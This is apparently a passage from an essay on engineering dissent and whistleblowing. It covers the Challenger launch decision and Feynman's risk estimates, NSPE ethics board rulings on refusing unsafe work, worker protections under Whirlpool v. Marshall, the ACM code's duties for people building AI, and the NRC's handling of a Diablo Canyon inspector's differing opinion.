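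Rudner's argument about the toxic drug suggests that the burden of proof should depend on how serious each mistake would be. A needless delay would have lasted about two days, since a NASA manager on the call expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday, while a mistaken launch could kill seven people. Mulloy's answer was that a 53°F rule would apply to later flights too, and NASA wanted to fly 24 times a year, often early in the morning. NASA's managers had good reason to demand better evidence before making such a rule permanent, but they could have waited until Thursday to launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

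The Commission also found that NASA had appeared to make a contractor prove a launch unsafe, but that finding concerned ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure safety because nobody knew where the ice would go. Rockwell's executives thought they had objected, but NASA's managers took the statement as a caution, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous. Although the ice did not cause the accident, Rockwell's experience shows the risk of softening an internal objection to stay on good terms with a customer.

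### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Commission and wrote an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, on how likely a shuttle was to fail. He reported estimates from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 for the loss of a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

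Managers and engineers were less clearly divided over the risk of individual parts. For the three main engines alone, NASA management claimed the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, were more optimistic than those at Marshall and estimated 1 in 10,000.

Feynman objected to how the managers had reached their estimate. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials answered that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were using the need for a crewed vehicle to be safe as evidence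 that the shuttle was safe.

Feynman found the same mistake in the "safety factor of three" that Thiokol's managers relied on during the teleconference. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, Feynman wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Without understanding why the erosion varied, nobody could say that it would stop at a third on the next flight.

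NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is one loss per 67.5 flights. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance would be less than one in a million. The comparison is rough, because NASA redesigned the booster joint after the Challenger accident, and Columbia broke up for a different reason, but no plausible adjustment would make the managers' figure credible.

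The flight record in January 1986 was far less informative. A run of 24 flights without a loss had a 79% chance if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about five to four. The useful evidence was the damage to the rings, which NASA had inspected after each flight while it kept flying the same joint design. Two people who weigh such evidence differently have a difference of professional opinion. The thousandfold gap between the risk estimates is harder to call a difference of professional opinion, because the managers had hardly any evidence for theirs.

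The gap between the two estimates also affects what the crew could be said to have consented to. If Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher on the crew, had agreed to fly at the risk the managers estimated, she would not have been agreeing to the higher risk the engineers estimated, let alone to the unknown risk of launching at 26°F. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

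### Whether the engineers presented their case badly

NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, put part of the blame on the engineers. He argued that they had the evidence to stop the launch but never drew the graph that would have shown it, with O-ring damage plotted against temperature for every flight. They focused their charts on flights with damage rather than those without, nearly all of which had launched in warm weather. Among the damaged flights, temperature seemed not to matter because leaks had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F.

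The full record does show more O-ring damage at lower temperatures. By the Commission's later count, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 250. A graph of these flights would have countered NASA's best objection, that a joint had also leaked at 75°F.

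Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They say that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights that night, and that Tufte's own graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also object that the graph scores damage of every kind, while Boisjoly was worried specifically about gas getting past a primary ring that was slow to seal. Boisjoly's argument was about how cold rubber behaves, with the January 1985 flight as support, and didn't depend on a trend across flights.

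Robison and his colleagues seem right that the engineers could not have properly drawn the graph Tufte asks for in an afternoon. Tufte's complaint is still partly fair, since Thiokol had been studying the joint for months and even a crude list of the undamaged flights would have helped. But the missing graph mattered so much only because NASA was asking for proof of danger. If NASA had instead asked Thiokol to show that the joint would work at 26°F, the engineers could not have done so with the same thin charts, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

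### Engineering decisions and management decisions

Mason's remark about hats implies that a launch decision can belong to managers. Harris, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering Ethics*, distinguish between "proper engineering decisions" and "proper management decisions". A decision belongs to engineers if it needs their technical expertise or falls under the ethical standards of their profession, especially the duty to protect public safety. It belongs to managers if it concerns matters that affect the organisation's wellbeing, such as cost, schedules or staffing, and does not force engineers to make unacceptable compromises to their technical or ethical standards.

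By that test, the engineers should have decided whether to launch at 26°F, because the decision depended on how rubber seals behave and lives were at risk. Mason and Lund, however, recalled a calm discussion of the facts, after which the remaining differences required a judgment call and were "therefore" a matter for management. Harris and his co-authors would reject that inference, because engineers also make judgment calls, and their judgment about a seal is better than a manager's. A university textbook chapter, *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, accuses Lund of letting the company's needs override his professional judgment.

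The distinction does not fit the facts neatly. According to the Los Angeles Times, all four managers who voted to launch were engineers themselves. Mason also had a technical argument, based on tests in which rings still sealed after Thiokol had cut large pieces out of them. He could have described the dispute as one group of engineers disagreeing with another. But the managers did not persuade the specialists, or even poll them, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer outside management spoke in favour of launching. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him.

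A harder problem is that every shuttle launch was dangerous. At a risk of 1 in 100, each flight with seven people aboard had an expected harm of 0.07 deaths, and engineers had no special authority to decide whether spaceflight was worth that. De George's point about how safe a cheap car should be applies here. The most defensible version of the distinction may be a veto that works in one direction. Managers can cancel a launch that engineers consider safe, for reasons such as money or weather at sea, but they should not overrule engineers who oppose a launch without new evidence that persuades those engineers. This rule leaves Congress and NASA free to decide whether to fly shuttles at all, and it would have prevented this launch. It would also cause many unnecessary delays, but those would harm NASA less than losing a crew.

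Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that after making his case he had seen no point in doing anything further. He thought the managers had faced a tough decision under pressure and made the wrong one.

### Complicity instead of prevention

Michael Davis thinks that theories like De George's, which justify disclosure by the harm it prevents, fit real whistleblowers badly in three ways, which he calls paradoxes. The paradox of burden, which the Pinto case raised, is that whistleblowers usually sacrifice far more than the small amount the duty assumes. The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal lies or fraud that injure nobody physically, or disasters that have already happened. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent anything, so De George's fifth condition would excuse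 nearly all of them from the duty.

His own theory rests on complicity. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who represents it, if:

1. she knows it through her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out;
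5. she has good grounds for both beliefs;
6. both beliefs are true.

No condition mentions the size of the harm or the odds of preventing it, and she need not have gone to the board first.

Davis applies the theory to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, given after the crew had died. Boisjoly worked at Thiokol by choice and had learned what he knew there. He believed the company was trying to mislead the government about the accident. He had helped prepare his superiors to testify about the joint, and he had fallen silent during the caucus, so if he said nothing to the Commission, Thiokol could use both his knowledge and his silence in its own account. Davis finds these beliefs well supported and knows of nothing that has since shown them to be false. He concludes that Boisjoly had a duty to testify as he did, whether or not it saved anyone.

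McDonald made a similar disclosure at a closed hearing. The broadcaster GPB reports that after a NASA official glossed over Thiokol's original advice, McDonald raised his hand and told the Commission that his company had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F.

Davis's theory demands much less of Boisjoly on the night of the launch. To have a duty to go public, an employee must believe that the organisation is doing serious wrong, and Boisjoly seems to have believed only that his managers were mistaken. An honest error about an O-ring is not the kind of wrong that makes everyone who worked on it complicit. The theory therefore creates no duty to go public for the many employees who simply think a risk estimate is too low. It applies once the company starts to hide the disagreement, and it is a better guide than De George's conditions for people who see their company mislead others.

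Neither theory offers much guidance on the option that mattered most that night, a telephone call to Reinartz's superior. Suppose McDonald thought the cold added a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, and that a call had an even chance of stopping the launch. With a crew of seven, the call would save 0.1 × 0.5 × 7 = 0.35 lives in expectation, though it would anger the customer and perhaps lose McDonald his job. That is a strong reason to call, and it needs no theory of disclosure because the call would have stayed inside the programme. McDonald may not have known that the call was necessary. He overheard part of a later call to the same superior, and wrote in his notes that he presumed the O-rings had come up while he was at the fax machine.

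Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the older approach and argues that Davis's paradoxes depend on misunderstanding it or on misreading cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. His main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure can badly damage a company's reputation, shareholders and staff. Preventing harm explains this easily, since people who will fly on the next shuttle want to know about the joint and have little interest in whether Boisjoly's conscience is clear.

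This seems right about the reasons for legal protection, and it also weakens the paradox of missing harm, because honest testimony about one accident can help prevent another. It is a less convincing reason to drop complicity altogether, because a law that protects whistleblowers and a duty to become one can have different grounds. The launch went ahead on Lund's approval, so he had more reason to speak than an accountant at Thiokol who happened to hear about the caucus, even if both could have prevented the same harm.

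### NASA's formal dissent process

Under NASA's current rules for managing space projects, *NPR 7120.5*, a team member in Boisjoly's position who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. To dissent formally, the person must judge the issue important enough for higher management to review and ask for the dissent to be recorded. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and each side's position and reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal again, as far as the NASA Administrator. NASA also has a separate approval process run by Technical Authorities, which it introduced after investigators of the Columbia accident called for engineering authority independent of the programme's managers.

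A joint statement of facts would have suited the O-ring dispute well. Each side would have had to write down how it interpreted the October flight at 75°F, and the statement would have gone to officials who did not know about the dispute. The process also reduces the personal risk of going over a manager's head, because the rules provide for it.

It still depends on somebody asking for it. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, every Thiokol engineer on the line stayed silent, and McDonald later told the Rogers Commission that even before the caucus he "never said I was opposed to the launch". Hardy had taken one of McDonald's technical remarks as support for launching. Time is another difficulty, since the caucus ended about twelve and a half hours before lift-off. NASA also now requires formal consent on the crew's behalf before accepting a risk to them, but that rule helps only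 if a manager classes the problem as an open risk. Mulloy believed the problem had been resolved at his level, which would have left nothing to put to the crew.

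## An engineers' ethics board on refusing unsafe work

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that after arguing against the Challenger launch, he saw no point in doing anything further. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed American engineers of every discipline, has a Board of Ethical Review that rules on whether objecting is enough. The board takes a short set of facts about an unnamed "Engineer A" and publishes an opinion on whether the engineer acted ethically.

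These opinions are better evidence of what one profession expects of its members than of what morality requires. According to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, they are not legal advice, and those from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code has changed. But the board has ruled on cases involving danger, money and honest technical disagreement, so comparing its rulings shows which of these it thought could create a duty.

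Under the main rule in NSPE's code, last revised in July 2019, engineers who are overruled when lives or property are at risk must tell their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also binds engineers to confidentiality, but the board treats protecting the public as the higher obligation. The main rule requires only notification, but a separate rule forbids engineers to complete or sign plans that break engineering standards and requires them to withdraw if the employer insists. Neither rule covers whether engineers should keep working on a design that meets every standard but still looks dangerous.

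### Rulings on danger and on money

In NSPE's Case 65-12, from 1965, one company's engineers reviewed plans for factory machinery that another company had designed. They believed the plans contained miscalculations and that the finished machine might endanger the lives of people near it. The designers replied that the plans were adequate and safe. The reviewers' managers then told them to build the machine.

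The board found that the reviewers had met their duty to warn, and then considered whether they should also refuse the work. The code at the time forbade engineers to complete, sign or seal unsafe plans. Nobody had asked the reviewers to sign anything, so the code, read literally, let them continue. The board thought that reading too narrow and said engineers should not take any part in engineering work that endangers the public. It concluded that the reviewers should refuse as long as they believed the machine was unsafe, even if they lost their jobs. By that standard, withholding a signature, as McDonald did before the Challenger launch, is not enough if the engineer keeps helping with the work.

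Like Davis's theory of complicity, this ruling does not depend on whether the refusal prevents anything. A utilitarian might object that the company will give the work to someone else, so the reviewers lose their jobs and the machine is just as dangerous. That is a fair point about a single refusal. But if every engineer followed the rule, the company could build the machine only by finding engineers who did not think it dangerous, and they would be hard to find if the company had badly miscalculated.

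The board took a different view of objections about quality and cost. In an earlier case, 61-10, it told engineers who disliked a cheaper redesign of a commercial product that this was a business decision, although they still had to point out any safety hazard. In NSPE's Case 82-5, an engineer who reviewed subcontractors' plans at a large defence contractor urged management to reject one subcontractor's work because it would cause excessive cost and delay. Management disagreed, put a critical memorandum in his file and placed him on three months' probation, but he kept pressing his objection.

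The board considered his case even though nobody had alleged any danger, reasoning that wasting public money affects the public's "welfare", which the code also mentions. It concluded that he had an ethical right, as a matter of personal conscience, to continue his campaign or report his concerns, but no duty to do either. The right meant only that his profession would not condemn him, and the board warned that he might well lose his job.

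Much therefore depends on how an engineer describes the problem. The engineer in Case 82-5 had also found deficiencies in the subcontractor's submissions. If he had shown that one of these deficiencies could make equipment fail and injure its users, the same memoranda might have started a dispute about safety, which he would have had a duty to pursue.

In NSPE's Case 84-5, *Engineer's Recommendation For Full-Time, On-Site Project Representative*, Engineer A thought the construction phase was so dangerous that the project needed a full-time representative on site. The client refused, saying this would cost too much, and Engineer A carried on without objecting. The board found that Engineer A had acted unethically and should have insisted on the representative or stopped work, though it admitted this might seem harsh.

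The ruling is harder to accept than the one about the machinery, because every project could have one more safeguard. Suppose the representative costs $100,000. If that halves a 1 in 10 chance of a death on site, the client is refusing to pay $2 million per life saved. If it halves a 1 in 1,000 chance, the price is $200 million per life saved, and the money would do much more good elsewhere. The board presumed that Engineer A had already weighed the costs against the benefits, so it didn't have to say which case it was judging. De George would say that the client may know more than the engineer about what the project can afford. The ruling could also discourage caution, since an engineer who has to resign over any rejected safeguard may recommend fewer of them. The ruling seems right only when the engineer believes the project would be unacceptably dangerous without the safeguard, and would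 say so if asked.

In NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, Case 88-6, the board went beyond refusal. A city engineer warned the city administrator that the sewage works could not handle the load when the food-canning season overlapped with the rains. He answered, "we will face the problem when it comes". She also spoke privately to city council members, against his orders. The administrator gave her responsibility for the sewage system to a technician who had worked under her, and threatened to dismiss her if she discussed the matter again. She kept advising the technician in secret. That winter, heavy storms left the ponds about to overflow into the river, a situation that state law required someone to report to the water pollution authority.

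The board held that she had not done enough. City officials had repeatedly ignored her, so they were no longer the "proper authorities", and she should have gone to the state. The board could not name the exact moment, but suggested she should have gone once she was reasonably certain that the city would not act and judged that a danger to the public was probable. This standard is much less demanding than De George's, which requires strong evidence that disclosure will work. The case was also easier than most, because the administrator was putting off a problem without ever claiming that her capacity figures were wrong, and the law already specified whom to tell.

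In these rulings, the board held that overruled engineers have an obligation to act when the public is in danger, but it left disputes about cost or quality to management or the engineer's conscience. The board was not always consistent about how strong the obligation is. In 1965 it wrote that the reviewers "should refuse", but in Cases 82-5 and 88-6 it described that ruling as finding them "ethically justified" in refusing, which is only a permission. In Case 88-6 it still stated that an engineer who finds a danger to the public has an obligation to report it and withdraw.

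### When both sides are competent and sincere

A company that rejects an engineer's estimate often has engineers of its own who honestly disagree with it. The board considered a disagreement between engineers in NSPE's Case 63-6, where two engineers testified before a state legislature, one for a series of low dams and the other for a single high dam. Each freely criticised the other's analysis. The board found that neither man had acted unethically, and it called the idea that every engineering problem has only one correct answer a fallacy. Engineers who agree on rainfall and soil can still differ about how to apply those facts and about uncertain quantities such as population growth.

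NSPE's Case 79-2 concerned public health, whereas a dispute over a dam can be about efficiency. A town was running out of landfill space, and two engineers agreed to design a hill of waste more than 100 feet higher than originally proposed. A third engineer, who lived in the town, said publicly that methane would spread into neighbouring property and that the landfill would pollute the groundwater. The board said the two designers would have had a duty to decline the work if the design was harmful. But they sincerely believed it was safe, so the board found that all three engineers had acted ethically. Both rulings predate 1980, but NSPE's Case 22-6 still draws on them.

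Together with the machinery case, this means that an engineer who thinks a machine will kill someone must refuse to build it, while another who reads the same plans and thinks it is safe may go ahead. This is coherent advice for individuals, since people can act only on what they believe, and it lets an engineer refuse without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But the people who will stand near the machine still don't know whether it is safe. In Case 65-12 the board therefore proposed sending the question to impartial experts, such as a technical society. In the landfill case it relied on open debate and a decision by public authorities. Neither happens automatically when the dispute is over a company's confidential risk assessment.

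Letting engineers refuse work based on sincere belief alone also produces false alarms. Suppose ten competent engineers review a safe machine, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If they err independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If any single refusal could stop the project, the company would lose about four in ten safe machines. If the company can replace whoever refuses, it loses far fewer, and it can still learn from how many engineers refused. Sincere belief therefore seems enough to justify withholding one's own work, but preventing other people from working requires better evidence.

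The board made a similar distinction in Case 84-4, which a later NSPE opinion describes. A client wanted a simpler design than his engineer had produced, and offered to pay for the drawings so that another engineer could finish the job. The first engineer refused to hand them over because he thought a simpler design could endanger the public. The board ruled that the duty to act on a danger depends on "verifiable facts or evidence", and that he had only a supposition about plans nobody had drawn yet. If the second engineer's plans later turned out to be dangerous, the first engineer would have to report them.

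Sincerity also does not excuse attacking a colleague's character. In another NSPE opinion, an engineer testified that a manufacturer's safety practices were inadequate, and the manufacturer's director of engineering told people, without offering any support, that the engineer was biased and unethical. The board presumed that the director was sincere but still found that he had acted unethically, because "reasonable engineers may differ reasonably". He could have raised his concerns with the engineer first, then gone to an engineering society or the state engineering board if he still had them. The same standard applies to an employee who calls a company's risk estimate dishonest when the evidence shows only that it may be wrong.

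### What the law protects

The board repeatedly warns engineers that they may lose their jobs, and its opinions can't prevent that. American law protects some people who refuse dangerous work, but mostly on other grounds. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Twelve days later a foreman told Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, who had complained about the screen that week, to work on a section of the old mesh. They refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

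The Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects such refusals. It applies when a worker acts in good faith, a reasonable person in the same position would see a real danger of death or serious injury, and there is too little time to get help from the regulator. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the hazard. The Court stressed the limits of this right, which lets employees avoid grave dangers to their own safety but not order the employer to remove the hazard or clear other people from the area. The employer may discipline or dismiss employees if a court later decides that they acted unreasonably.

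This regulation would not protect the reviewers in Case 65-12, because they feared for people who would later work near the machine, and there was plenty of time to call in an inspector. The law also sets a stricter standard for the worker's belief than the board did, since it does not protect a worker whose fear is honest but unreasonable.

Some other laws do cover danger to the public. *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, a guide from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, says that a truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle that he reasonably fears will seriously injure him or members of the public. Seamen have a similar right. The guide also lists seven laws that protect employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate those laws. This helps an engineer whose employer is breaking one of them, but does little for an engineer who thinks a lawful product is too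 dangerous. Separate rules protect disclosure.

An AI researcher who thinks a model might kill everyone on Earth is, strictly speaking, worried about personal safety too. But a forecast of catastrophe within a few years would not satisfy the *Whirlpool* rule, which would require the researcher to show that a reasonable person would see a real danger and that the danger was too urgent to wait for an inspection.

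### What the computing profession asks instead

Few people who build AI systems hold an engineering licence, so NSPE's code does not bind them and no state board can discipline them for ignoring it. Their refusal also has less effect, because an AI company can release a model without a licensed engineer's seal, while a building project may need one. Rick Guerra of NSPE has argued that a person with professional credentials should oversee an AI project and have the authority to approve or reject its methods.

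The nearest equivalent for AI staff is the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018). Its duty to speak up internally is broader than NSPE's, because computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" whether or not anyone has overruled them. According to the code, whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do nothing, but misguided reports can themselves do harm. Computing professionals may disclose confidential information only to appropriate authorities, and only where it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code.

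The ACM code leaves more to the individual on refusing work. It makes a professional's own ethical judgment "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment. An AI engineer who believes that a model endangers the public must report the risk, but the code doesn't explicitly require her to stop working on the model. In effect, ACM gives her roughly the same freedom in a safety dispute that NSPE gave the defence engineer in a dispute about money. Every ACM member has to commit to the code, and ACM can act against those who break it, but people can build AI systems without joining.

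The code is stricter about the systems themselves. It calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it requires the developers to reassess them frequently as people use the system, or not deploy it. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, as a normal flight readiness review does. An employee who finds that her company has released such a system and stopped reassessing its risks can point to a clear breach. If the company does reassess them, but she thinks its tests are too weak or too infrequent, the dispute is again a difference of professional opinion, and the code doesn't provide for impartial experts like those NSPE's board recommended in 1965.

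## Diablo Canyon and the formal differing opinion of a nuclear inspector

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants, gives its own staff access to something close to the impartial experts that NSPE's board recommended in 1965. An employee who thinks the agency is wrong about a safety question can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues reviews. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one, arguing that the plant was running outside the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his argument and his later appeal.

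Peck worked for the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the company that runs the plant. A PG&E engineer with the same worry could have taken it to the NRC. Outside the agency, Peck could have turned only to politicians, journalists or the public.

### Dissent and whistleblowing in the NRC's early guidelines

In *A Survey of Policies and Procedures Applicable to the Expression of Differing Professional Opinions* (1978), the NRC defined two kinds of dissenter. Someone with a differing professional opinion holds a view that bears on public health or safety and departs from an existing policy or a proposed staff position. A whistleblower is a federal employee who discloses government waste, abuse or corruption outside his own organisation.

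These definitions differ in what the employee alleges and whom the employee tells. Neither covers an employee who takes an honest technical disagreement outside the agency, as Peck eventually did.

The NRC also listed requirements for a fair procedure, including freedom from retaliation, time to prepare a case, and a second channel for anyone who distrusts the usual one. If several levels of management failed to settle a dispute, the NRC wanted the details put on the public record. It accepted that some disagreements cannot be resolved, and in those cases it asked for a full discussion and clear reasons.

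### How the programme works

Under the current rules, the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), a case goes through these steps:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers, then files a form that sets out the agency's position, the employee's own view and what might happen if the agency does not adopt it.
2. A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the dispute informally.
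3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. One comes from a list of names the employee may supply. None should have authority over the employee or, as far as possible, have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, and must ignore the employee's motives and qualifications.
4. The panel reports to a senior official, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. That official need not follow the panel's advice but must give reasons.
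5. The employee may appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Their decision is final.
6. If the employee wants the case file published, managers decide how much of it to release.

NASA's dissent procedure moves a dispute up through management, whereas the NRC adds a panel of people from outside the dispute. But the head of an office still rules on complaints about that office's own work. A dispute can also take more than ten months even if the NRC meets its targets, which are 135 business days to decide a case and 77 to decide an appeal, with 15 days allowed for lodging the appeal. The rules allow faster action on an immediate danger.

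NRC employees whose differing opinions are rejected must still carry out the tasks that follow from the decision. NSPE's board told the machinery reviewers in Case 65-12 to refuse instead. The two rules are compatible when the dissenter sees no serious danger in the task, but they conflict if she thinks it will kill someone. The NRC does let its employees take safety concerns to its Inspector General, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints.

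The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2014) is a lighter process for documents that the agency has not yet issued. An employee who helped to write or review a draft can record an objection on a form. The official due to sign the document reads the form, then either signs or sends the draft back for more work. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. An employee who still disagrees after publication can file a differing professional opinion on the same point.

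### What Peck objected to

Diablo Canyon's two reactors stand on the Pacific coast between Los Angeles and San Francisco. In a letter to Senator Barbara Boxer, Peck (2015) described the three earthquake analyses in PG&E's licence application. Each has a peak ground acceleration, measured in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity:

| Analysis | Peak acceleration | Purpose, according to Peck |
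| --- | --- | --- |
| Design Earthquake | 0.2 g | The strongest earthquake reasonably expected in the plant's lifetime |
| Double Design Earthquake | 0.4 g | The strongest possible at the site, after which the reactors must still shut down safely |
| Hosgri Event | 0.75 g | A magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the offshore Hosgri fault, as an extra case beyond the design requirements |

The discovery of another offshore fault, the Shoreline, in 2008 led to new studies. In 2011 PG&E reported that the Shoreline fault and two others could each shake the plant more strongly than the 0.4 g assumed in the analysis. The Associated Press reported that shaking from the San Luis Bay fault could exceed that level by as much as 75%, which implies about 0.7 g.

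The NRC's staff pointed out that the plant had already passed an evaluation for stronger shaking from the Hosgri fault. Peck thought comparing accelerations was meaningless, because PG&E had used more lenient methods and assumptions for the Hosgri analysis. For example, the stricter analysis at 0.4 g gave about twice as much stress on the mechanisms that drive the control rods as the Hosgri analysis did at 0.75 g. He argued that the licence required PG&E to put the new faults through the stricter analysis, and that some equipment would then exceed its limits.

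In an email that the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, Peck wrote that his filing was "really not about seismic technical issues". He assumed that all the seismic evaluations were correct. He objected to the method the NRC had used to judge the plant acceptable, and questioned its authority to accept that method without a licence amendment. An amendment would have required public notice and let people request a hearing. Peck wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E showed that the equipment could withstand the extra stress or the NRC approved exemptions.

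This dispute over the licence also has moral content. About half a million people live within 50 miles of the plant, and the licence conditions are the closest thing they have to an agreement about the risk. A safety margin protects them less if the company can restore it on paper by switching to a less conservative calculation.

Peck's reading of the licence was at least defensible. In October 2011 PG&E had asked the NRC to let it use the Hosgri method for the safe-shutdown requirement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, a post by a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, reports that internal documents show the NRC's reviewers planning to reject the request. The group's conclusion that there is little doubt Peck was right goes too far, because a faulty request for a new method does not prove that the plant was breaking its existing licence.

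### The panel, the appeal and the newspapers

Peck first objected through the non-concurrence process in 2012, and within weeks the NRC said the plant was operating safely. He filed his differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013, and the programme manager sent it to the director of the office whose position he disputed. When Peck heard who might sit on the panel, he warned that one candidate worked in the same division as a colleague who had largely shaped the agency's view. By his account, the colleague had also made allegations about him to the Inspector General over the dispute, and the Inspector General had cleared him. He raised the same conflict about another candidate, who did join the panel.

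The NRC's target for a decision was then 120 days, but this one took 302. Officials attributed the four extensions to factors including a government shutdown, the complexity of the issue and the need to get information from PG&E. The panel and the director both sided with the agency. Peck appealed in June 2014, and Mark Satorius, the executive director for operations, rejected the appeal on 9 September, almost 14 months after the original filing.

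Two weeks before that ruling, the Associated Press published a story about Peck's confidential filing without naming its source. Peck declined to comment. Friends of the Earth, which wants the plant closed, says in its statement *Diablo Canyon* that he had asked the NRC to make the dissent public. The agency released the case file on 10 September with his agreement. PG&E published a new earthquake study the same morning, according to *Solid Ground* in the local newspaper New Times.

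According to the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2014), Satorius said a "compelling basis" for his decision was that he and Peck had agreed there was no "immediate or significant safety concern". According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck believed that running a reactor outside its design limits erodes safety margins, and that this has contributed to nuclear accidents. He had never said an accident was imminent.

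The agreement was a good reason not to shut the reactors overnight, but it did not settle Peck's question about the licence, which the NRC answered separately. In emails from the week of the ruling, NRC officials wrote that the plant remained within its approved design and licensing basis. The agency's published reply held that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method", the Santa Barbara Independent reported. The two sides had a real difference of professional opinion about what the rules meant. But if several methods were acceptable, somebody had to choose among them, and Peck complained that the agency had chosen without involving the public.

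In January 2015 Peck wrote to Senator Boxer that he had "fully exhausted" the internal processes, and that the NRC had been more interested in justifying past decisions than in the issues he raised. The letter meets De George's third condition for a permitted disclosure better than anything the Ford engineers did. It less clearly meets the first, which requires serious harm. A reactor accident would be disastrous, but Peck had accepted that there was no significant safety concern. The letter needed little justification, because the NRC had already published the case file and a senator is a proper person to tell about concerns with a federal agency.

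### Later studies and licensing decisions

PG&E's 2014 study found that the Shoreline fault was longer than earlier research had suggested and could produce a slightly stronger earthquake. The company still expected it to cause less violent shaking than the Hosgri fault. Ten years later, a state review panel also named the Hosgri as the main source of earthquake risk at the plant (Seitz, Johnson and colleagues, *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, 2024). By then PG&E had raised its estimate of how fast the Hosgri slips, which suggests a greater hazard.

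The NRC was therefore probably right about which fault matters most. That does not refute Peck, who had accepted the seismology from the start. The absence of a damaging earthquake since 2013 provides almost no evidence about the risk, because everyone expected such an earthquake to be rare.

PG&E later applied to run the reactors for another twenty years, and opponents tried to raise earthquake risk in the licence renewal proceeding. A licensing board refused them a hearing in July 2024, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace's *Brief on Appeal of LBP-24-06* (2024) called the refusal arbitrary. In July 2025 the NRC ruled that seismic risks fall outside the scope of licence renewal, according to a letter that opponents sent to Senator Alex Padilla, *NRC final decisions refuse to grapple with serious seismic risk at Diablo* (2025). The opponents say the NRC's chairman had promised Padilla in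 2023 that the agency would consider those risks. Because the ruling was about scope, it does not show that Peck misread the licence, but it left his side without the public hearing they wanted.

### Whether the programme changes decisions

Peck's opinion of the process seems to have worsened. In September 2014, he wrote in his *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with his letter to Boxer four months later.

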